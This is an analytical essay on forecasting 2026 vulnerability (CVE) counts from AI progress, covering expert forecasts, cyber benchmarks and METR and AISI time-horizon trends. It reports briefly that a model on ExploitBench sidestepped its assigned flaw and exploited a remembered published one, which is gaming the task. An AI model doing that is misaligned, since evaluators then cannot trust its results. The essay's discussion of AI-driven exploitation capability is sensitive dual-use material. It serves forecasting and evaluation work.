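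Ptacek reasoned that most vulnerabilities belong to well-documented types, which models have learned along with a vast amount of source code. Finding one means searching for a known type of mistake that outside data can reach. An agent can test whether a suspected flaw works, and it doesn't get bored. Ptacek also had evidence from Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, who had used Claude Opus 4.6 and a very simple script to find 500 validated high-severity flaws.

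Ptacek's essay contains no CVE forecast, so we can't calculate its error. Ptacek was right about the timing of the change and, as far as anyone can tell, its cause. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the monthly CVE count more than doubled between April and August. The change was more gradual than Ptacek suggested, since the count rose for seven months in a row. The claim that agents might do most high-impact research is still hard to check because discoverers rarely disclose their tools.

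Ptacek also asked whether open-source projects could keep up with a steady supply of real, serious flaws. At least one project, the widely used data-transfer tool curl, has changed its rules to cope with the volume, though mostly because of minor flaws. Since 26 October, its maintainers have required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public so that more people can help with them, Cornelißen reports.

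The veteran researchers Ptacek consulted all agreed with the direction of the forecast, but some doubted that the change would be as large as predicted. One expected layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even once flaws were easy to find, and thought the best results would still need specialised analysis tools. Another thought agents would mostly produce variations on published techniques, leaving the most original work to people. Even if both were right, CVE counts might not be affected much, because a flaw can get a CVE number even if nobody can exploit it, and variations on known mistakes count as much as original discoveries.

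### Grimes's 100,000

In *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, written for the security training company KnowBe4 on 24 March, Grimes (2026) predicted more than 100,000 CVEs for the year, which was then on pace for just over 57,000. The year's count passed 100,000 in November.

This forecast was bold because the catalogue needed to average about 9,500 new entries a month after March to reach 100,000 by the end of the year, and March had fewer than 6,000.

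Grimes's reasoning was weaker than his forecast. He first argued that people were using AI to write far more software, often without checking its security, and that more code means more bugs. He thought the amount of code was growing by much more than 100% a year, but said he had no firm figures. AI-written code may well be adding vulnerabilities, but it can't explain the flaws that agents have found in old code, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, or why the count rose so quickly after April. His second argument, that AI would find flaws people had missed, fits the evidence much better. He didn't show how he got 100,000 from either argument.

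The prediction also said that most of these flaws would be zero-days, and whether that was right depends on the definition. Grimes describes a zero-day as a flaw that attackers use before the public or the vendor knows about it, or before there is a patch. More than 50,000 such flaws in a year is implausible, given that Google's analysts counted 90 in 2025 under a similar definition. He seems to have taken a statistic about exploited vulnerabilities, most of which he says are zero-days, and applied it to all published ones. If "zero-day" just means a flaw that the developers didn't know about, the claim may be true, but it is much less alarming.

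### Method or luck?

One way to compare the forecasts is by the probability each gave to the result. FIRST's interval implied about a 10% chance of more than 100,000 CVEs. If someone reasoning from AI capabilities had put the chance at 50%, a total above 100,000 would favour their forecast by five to one. That is meaningful evidence, but a single lucky year could easily produce it. Neither Ptacek nor Grimes gave a probability, so this comparison is hypothetical.

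There is also a selection problem, because people remember forecasts that came true. Ptacek writes that technologists had spent two years predicting a flood of vulnerabilities from coding agents, and that they were right for the wrong reasons. Anyone who predicted the flood for 2024 or 2025 was too early, and few articles now quote them.

A simple extrapolation made in April would have come much closer to the actual total than FIRST's revision, but by luck. The monthly count grew by an average of 9.7% a month between January and April 2026, and continuing that growth to December gives about 90,000 for the year. The same method applied to August through November 2025 would have predicted that the monthly count would fall by about 5% a month. The April extrapolation did well because the growth that followed was even faster.

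Ptacek's method seems the soundest. He identified a specific cause, had seen evidence of it before it had much effect on the counts, and gave a timescale short enough that his forecast could be proved wrong. But he had no way to estimate how many CVEs would result from agents' new ability to find vulnerabilities. Grimes did forecast a number, but without a method for deriving it.

### Including a known cause in the forecast

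FIRST's wide interval was its most useful result. A security team that planned for the upper bound of 118,000 CVEs was nearly ready for the real total, which was about twice the median forecast. The interval also helped by extending further above the median than below it. A symmetric interval with the same lower bound would have ended at about 89,000, a total the catalogue passed at the start of November.

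But a wide interval doesn't correct a median that leaves out a known cause of change. Leverett told Computer Weekly that the team had discussed how emerging technologies might widen the range, and that this made them more comfortable publishing it. They could also have estimated the probability of that happening separately.

Suppose that in February a forecaster had seen a 30% chance that AI agents would double the year's total, and had kept FIRST's forecast for the other 70%. The chance of exceeding any number x is then:

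P(total > x) = 0.7 × P(total > x in an ordinary year) + 0.3 × P(total > x in a year of doubling)

If both cases have the same relative spread, the combined median is about 71,000 and the 90% interval is roughly 32,000 to 180,000. The chance of more than 100,000 CVEs rises from 10% to 27%. The median is still far too low because this forecaster thought an ordinary year more likely, but the actual total is well inside the interval. The 30% is a judgement about AI, which the forecaster could not have derived from past CVE counts.

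## What do benchmark scores reveal about future discoveries?

In February 2026, FIRST's forecasters saw almost no sign of AI in past CVE counts, but models' benchmark scores were already high. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported a 90% success rate for breaking into a set of web applications without a description of their flaws. Scores like this were a useful warning that more discoveries were coming, but they were little help in predicting how many, because most benchmarks measure exploitation rather than discovery.

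### What the main tests measure

*CyberGym* (2025) introduced a test built from 1,507 old vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. For each one, the model gets the source code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. This takes skill, but the model doesn't have to discover the flaw.

Cybench has 40 puzzles from professional-level hacking contests. In each puzzle, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with real flaws, and the model has to cause one of eight kinds of harm, such as reading protected files. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 applications in a harder version that gives the model no description of the flaw and no source code. The model therefore has to find the flaws itself, although OpenAI's security experts considered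 them relatively straightforward.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test more advanced exploitation. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and the change that fixed it, and earns up to 16 points for steps towards running its own code. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers 898 flaws (869 in a later version) in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The model starts with a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and gets credit only if it uses that flaw to run unauthorised code.

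| Test | Earlier scores | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | About 20% (best in June 2025), 74% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
| CVE-Bench | 87% (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |
| Cybench | 55% (best in a February 2026 survey) | Close to the maximum (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| ExploitBench | 69% (Mythos Preview), 78% (Claude Mythos 5) | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
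| ExploitGym | 26% (GPT-5.5), 30% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | 42% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The September scores for ExploitBench and ExploitGym are from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier ExploitBench scores are from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped some older tests because scores were too close to the maximum. OpenAI dropped CVE-Bench in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic dropped CyberGym in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

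Scores on the same benchmark can differ greatly between sources. On 4 February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) listed the best CVE-Bench score as 12.5%. OpenAI published a score of 90% the next day. The set-ups differed, but a forecaster who had read only the survey would have thought that models still performed poorly on the benchmark.

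Small differences in scoring also affect the results. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, while OpenAI later reported 30.3% for its newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score isn't evidence of a decline, because GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specialised model and the test's makers had changed the test. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw, so Astra's 100% means it fully exploited every flaw at least once. Anthropic also counts individual runs, and Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410, or 54%.

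### How a ceiling hides progress

When scores approach 100%, large improvements look small. Odds show this better than percentages. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

When a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, its odds of success increase ninefold, from 1 to 9. Another ninefold increase, to odds of 81, raises the success rate to 98.8%. The same improvement in odds therefore adds 40 points to the score the first time and fewer than 9 the second.

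Flawed tasks make this worse by lowering the highest achievable score. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects the problem is larger. Estimates of progress depend heavily on how many tasks are assumed to be solvable. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the best score rose from about 20% to 85.6%. The odds of success on solvable tasks rose 24-fold if every task is solvable, 34-fold if 95% are, and 68-fold if only 90% are. ExploitGym estimates that models can fully exploit only 60% to 70% of its original 898 flaws, so a score in the forties is closer to the maximum than it looks.

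None of these multipliers applies directly to the number of vulnerabilities found. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 1,000 flaws and its odds then improve ninefold. If it found 900 before, it now finds about 988, or 10% more. If the flaws were so difficult that it found only 10 before, it now finds about 83, over eight times as many. To turn a better score into a forecast, we would need to know how many undiscovered flaws there are at each level of difficulty, and benchmarks don't measure that.

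### Epoch AI's combined index

One way around saturation is to combine old and new tests. Epoch AI put about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI, by adapting its general index of AI capabilities. Averaging the percentages wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The usual solution is to estimate every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, with a formula such as

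score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the formula's scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

When some models have taken several tests, we can use their scores to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model X scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one. Its odds of success are 9 on the old test and 1/4 on the new one, a difference of a factor of 36. Model Y takes only the new test and scores 50%, which is odds of 1. If scores on both tests rise equally steeply with ability, Y should have odds of about 36 on the old test, or a score of 97%, which we can compare with the scores of models that took only the old test.

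Epoch AI then plotted the index against models' release dates and fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025. A model's "months ahead" is the number of extra months the trend would have taken to reach its score. If the line rises 2 points a month and a model is 14 points above it, the model is 7 months ahead.

By this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The difference was also hard to see on tests where scores were near the maximum.

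At the old pace, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released in July, got there sooner, at least on ExploitBench, where it scored 70% compared with 69% for Mythos Preview.

But much of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests of exploitation: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, simulated attacks on computer networks, and a test in which models steal simulated money from flawed financial programs.

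### When the score stood still and the count doubled

Anthropic has an internal test that scores discovery and exploitation separately. It uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The model gets a fully patched version of the program and no clues about where to look. A crash involving misuse of memory earns the lowest grade, and taking control of the program earns the highest.

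| Model | Runs in which it found a flaw | Top-grade exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The last three models find flaws about equally well but differ greatly in how well they exploit them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, so exploitation scores partly reflect what a company chooses to teach its models.

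The discovery score hardly changed between Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, but the monthly CVE count nearly doubled over the same months. Anyone who assumed that discoveries rise in line with this score would not have predicted the increase.

Several plausible reasons could explain the mismatch. A run counts as a success once the model finds a single flaw, so a model that could find ten in the same library gets no extra credit. The score also doesn't depend on how many people use the model or how much searching they pay for. Many of September's CVEs probably came from searches in earlier months. Some of the 830 targets may also have no crash-causing flaws left, in which case the highest possible score could be about 80%.

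### Newer tests of open-ended discovery

In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Several public ones exist now.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removes the descriptions from CyberGym-style tasks. Agents get a program containing at least one known flaw and have to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. Each of the 920 tasks has a limit of 90 minutes and $10. GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% of tasks and produced a working repair in 65.9%, but it fixed the flaw the researchers had in mind in only 22.2%. In many of the other cases, it had found a different flaw.

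A benchmark that counted only the intended flaw would therefore have left out about two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes. *SWE-Test* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so the share of known flaws that an agent finds does not measure the share of all flaws that it finds.

Scores on this test also depend heavily on the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 39.7% of tasks with the $10 limit and 66.3% without it.

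*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, which is probably the hardest of the new tests. It contains 132 flaws in applications' own rules about what each user may do. One flaw let a user create an access token for an administrator's account, when users should only be able to create tokens for their own. The program doesn't crash and the request looks normal, so an agent has to work out what the rule was supposed to be.

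The best of the six agents tested on AnonVul used Claude Opus 4.8 and succeeded in 23.11% of attempts, and 69 of the 132 tasks were not solved by any agent. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. Yang and colleagues then allowed more time and money on a set of difficult tasks, but only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. Twenty of those attempts used GPT-6 Astra, and all 20 were blocked. AnonVul therefore leaves room for higher scores, but it has no real result for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026.

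Other researchers have built tests for finding flaws across whole codebases. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks in which the agent must find and repair planted flaws without knowing their type, location or number. *VulnGym* (2026) has 408 entries drawn from 184 real security advisories.

### Remembered answers and familiar bugs

Models learn from public text, which includes descriptions of old vulnerabilities and their fixes. This can inflate scores on any test built from old flaws. OpenAI reports that on one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead.

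OpenAI responded by building a similar test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%, compared with 100% on the original test, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Remembering flaws from training doesn't explain the whole drop. The newer test is stricter, some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, and OpenAI says that a limit on the number of steps held Sol back. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

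The evidence from discovery tests is mixed. Yang and colleagues removed product names and other identifying details from their applications. When they restored those details for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. But Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended (19.4% and 18.8%).

Both results could be right if models benefit from general knowledge of the software as well as from having read about the particular flaw. Knowing how a well-known program handles user accounts, for example, is a legitimate advantage that an agent would also have when searching real software for new flaws. In that case, AnonVul's anonymised scores understate what agents can do in practice.

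Benchmarks contain only flaws that someone has already found. CyberGym-E2E's tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, so they are memory errors that random inputs could expose. *HoF-Bench* (2026) uses CVEs that an AI system found first, but they all come from AISLE, a company that sells such systems. Success on flaws found by one search method may not carry over to flaws that all methods have so far missed.

### Comparing scores with confirmed vulnerabilities

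Ideally, researchers would give several models the same live software and the same budget, then compare their scores with the number of flaws that maintainers confirm. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with five agents and 13 Android apps in current use.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 495 automatic checks, most of them for rules that a particular app should enforce. For example, only the Home Assistant app should be able to report a phone's location, because its server can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. Each check detects a broken rule rather than a known flaw, so it can catch attacks that use flaws nobody knew about. The researchers then identified the flaw behind each successful attack by repeating the attack on repaired versions of the app.

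The table averages each agent's success rate with and without access to source code. An agent had two tries at each task.

| Model | Tasks with a successful attack | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20% | 6 |

The two rankings are identical. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1.9 times GLM-5.2's success rate and found 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities. This is encouraging, but both columns come from the same runs, so some agreement was inevitable. We can't infer from this whether a score on CyberGym or ExploitBench would predict discoveries in other software. Opus 5 also declined to continue in 42.4% of its runs, which affected the results.

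The agents often found the same flaws. Their individual totals add up to 52, but together they found only 19 distinct vulnerabilities, and three of those accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Another good agent may therefore add far fewer new vulnerabilities to a search than you would expect from its score.

The project as a whole found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Maintainers had validated 12 of them when Zhang and colleagues wrote, and 6 had public CVE entries. A low score doesn't rule out real discoveries. *CyberGym* led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, even though the best agents at the time scored only about 20%.

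Real-world evidence is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's count of high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in free usage for the organisations in Project Glasswing. The maintainers of curl, who had already used several AI tools on their code, got only one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities a model finds in a program may depend more on how thoroughly others have already searched it than on the model's benchmark score.

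Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding vulnerabilities were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. These advantages could raise the number of published CVEs by saving reviewers' time, but they wouldn't show up in a benchmark that measures only success rates.

### What benchmarks can add to a forecast

Benchmarks are most useful for predicting which abilities will arrive next, and roughly when. The best CyberGym score rose from about 20% in June 2025 to at least 74% with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and the CVE count began to climb that spring. A forecaster who noticed the rising scores could have raised the probability of a surge without predicting its size. In the earlier example, a 30% chance that AI would double the year's total implied a 27% chance of more than 100,000 CVEs. Raising the chance of doubling to 60% because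 of the benchmark results would have raised the chance of more than 100,000 CVEs to 44%.

A single episode isn't enough to establish the usual delay between a rise in benchmark scores and a rise in the number of vulnerabilities found. The order in which models gained abilities is clearer. They first became good at triggering flaws from a description and at finding memory errors in open-source code. Their ability to build exploits for difficult targets came later and is still improving quickly. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a private test in which agents find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

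Flaws in applications' own rules may be the next kind that AI finds in large numbers. If the odds of success on AnonVul grew 24-fold in a year, as they did on CyberGym, the best score would rise from 23% in October 2026 to about 88% in October 2027. AnonVul scores could rise more slowly, since bigger budgets and better agent software may have contributed to CyberGym's rise along with better models. Still, CyberGym's rise is a good reason to expect AI to find many more permission and workflow flaws in 2027, especially in web applications, where automated tools that look for crashes have helped little.

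## What does the growing length of tasks agents can complete imply?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. It appeals to forecasters because it has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score, which can't go above 100%. On security tasks, the horizons of leading models have recently doubled about every five months. Two more years at that pace would make them roughly 30 times longer. The number of vulnerabilities found could grow much more slowly, because it also depends on how difficult the remaining flaws are and how many searches people run.

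### Measuring a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

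The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which is easiest to write using the odds of success:

odds = (h / t)^k

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the odds of success on a 1-hour task are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. The chance falls to 50% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. The same model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, so anyone comparing horizons needs to check which success rate each one uses.

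The final step is to plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again helps only with tasks where its results vary.

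### How fast are horizons growing?

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five security benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses its own tasks, in which a model has to identify and exploit weaknesses in a target system. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

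Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives estimates of how long it takes for the length of tasks agents can complete to double, ranging from about 6 months for the whole period since 2019 to about 3 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, using an 80% success rate and models released since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

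The table converts each estimate into growth over 24 months, which is 2^(24/d) for a doubling time of d months.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time in months | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 | 5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | – | 8 | 8 times |
| METR | Since 2019 | 6.4 | 13 times |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 | 19 times |
| Peters | Five years to mid-2025 | 5 | 28 times |
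| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 | 34 times |
| METR | Since 2023 | 4.3 | 48 times |
| AISI, from METR's data | Since late 2024 | 4.2 | 53 times |
| The same, with Mythos Preview | Since late 2024 | 4.0 | 64 times |
| METR | Since 2024 | 2.9 | 300 times |

Lyptus estimated that the best models of early 2026 had a time horizon of about 3 hours. By early 2028, that horizon would reach about 25 hours if it grew 8-fold, just over 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) if it grew 34-fold, and nearly five working weeks if it grew 64-fold.

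The groups agree much more closely on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are. In July 2025 Peters found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes on security tasks. METR's current estimate for OpenAI's o3, released that April, is two hours. The groups used different tasks and estimated human times differently, so using one group's horizon as the starting point for another's trend requires some caution.

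### Results since the spring

AISI found that two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of its earlier estimates of the security trend, but said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could read and write.

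METR had similar trouble measuring an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR does not give precise estimates above that length.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. One task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

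AISI's latest results come from a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. It had not planted a route into the network, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers didn't know were there. This test is closer to real vulnerability discovery than most security tests are, but we can't calculate a doubling time from results on one range. The Lyptus trend ends with models from early 2026, so it doesn't include any of these models.

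Even people who know these measurements well have underestimated the growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would be below 15 hours. Two months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

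### Is progress itself speeding up?

All the growth figures in the table assume a constant doubling time. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information, has since concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes these findings.

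Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's published chart and found that it also fits a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump that has already happened would raise a forecast for 2028 much less than a permanent doubling of the pace would.

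METR's finding is based largely on a general index of capabilities, not on time horizons. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, AISI's doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.35 months, and growth over two years would rise from 34-fold to about 1,200-fold. Using the ends of METR's interval, growth would be 100-fold or 41,000-fold. This calculation counts some of the acceleration twice, because AISI's trend runs to February 2026, after METR's slower baseline period ended in October 2025.

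The acceleration could also compound, as better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who takes that seriously should treat it as a separate scenario with its own probability, since a doubling time fitted to 2025 would provide very little information about it.

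### How reliable are the measurements?

The biggest weakness of these measurements is the shortage of long tasks. AISI has only six that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. METR doubled its number of such tasks to 31 in January 2026, but it had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. The results are therefore imprecise, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

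The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, its estimate of the task length one version of GPT-4 could complete fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over 24 months, that raises the projected growth from 21-fold to 48-fold.

AISI's trend also rests on few models. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over two years, that range corresponds to growth of between 28-fold and 58-fold.

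Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every expert estimate is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is twice as long too, but the slope of the line stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

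Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many security horizons were in that easier range in 2025. The best models in Peters's results had horizons of 6 minutes, and AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes for 80% success. If security tasks follow the same pattern, some of the rapid growth in horizons since then came from models moving through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

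Limits on tokens, by contrast, can make measured horizons understate what models can do. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the Lyptus doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time, but it says success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. Recent models also gain the most from larger budgets. A trend measured under a fixed limit therefore probably understates how quickly the best achievable performance is rising, though how much of that performance people use depends on the price of tokens.

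Tests also differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that extrapolated METR horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's real internal work and 41 times longer than on Google's. At AISI's pace, horizons would take two years to grow 33-fold, and Naam says the gap is widening.

This objection is weaker for some kinds of bug hunting than for research in general. METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and so does the search for a memory error, because the program either crashes or doesn't. Flaws in an application's own rules, like those in AnonVul, are harder to check automatically, so time horizons are probably a better guide to how well AI will find memory errors.

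### Does a 34-fold longer horizon mean 34 times as many vulnerabilities?

The record so far doesn't support a fixed link between the length of tasks agents can complete and the monthly CVE count. At AISI's pace, task length grew almost sixfold between January 2025 and January 2026, but the monthly CVE count barely changed. From January to November 2026, the same pace implies about 4.4-fold growth in task length, and the monthly count rose fourfold.

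One reason is that a search for bugs can be split into many short tasks. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats looking for needles in a haystack the same way, because many workers could share the job. Carlini and colleagues split up their search for bugs by giving each copy of Mythos Preview a different file. According to The Decoder, the security company Palo Alto Networks says that three weeks of analysis with recent models matched a year of manual testing. That is a large increase in output, but it doesn't show that the models could complete a year-long task. People can find many more bugs by running more searches, even if the length of task that models can complete stays the same.

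A longer horizon allows an agent to find flaws that take longer to uncover. An expert might spot a missing length check in one file in an hour, but need weeks to find a flaw that arises only when three parts of a program interact. As horizons grow, agents become able to find flaws of the second kind, having already been able to find most of the first. Nobody knows how many hard flaws there are, and we can't measure their difficulty directly because we can't time an expert on a bug that no one has found.

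Some long tasks add no vulnerabilities to the count. For example, Palo Alto Networks saw models combine several flaws rated low severity into a critical attack, which makes the existing flaws more dangerous without increasing their number.

The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that a higher score on a measure of AI ability is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how many times better it is at anything in the real world. A small increase in the score could correspond to a large increase in what the model can do, or the reverse.

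### The same growth with two different sets of bugs

Two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 undiscovered bugs in their software. Most of the first company's bugs are easy to find, perhaps because nobody has looked carefully before. At the second company, experts have already removed most of the easy ones. An agent makes one attempt at each bug, and its 50% horizon then grows 34-fold, from 3 hours to 102. The chances below come from the odds formula with k = 1.

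| Time an expert would need | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Bugs at the first company | Bugs at the second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 99% | 800 | 10 |
| 10 hours | 23% | 91% | 150 | 40 |
| 100 hours | 3% | 50% | 40 | 150 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.3% | 9% | 10 | 800 |

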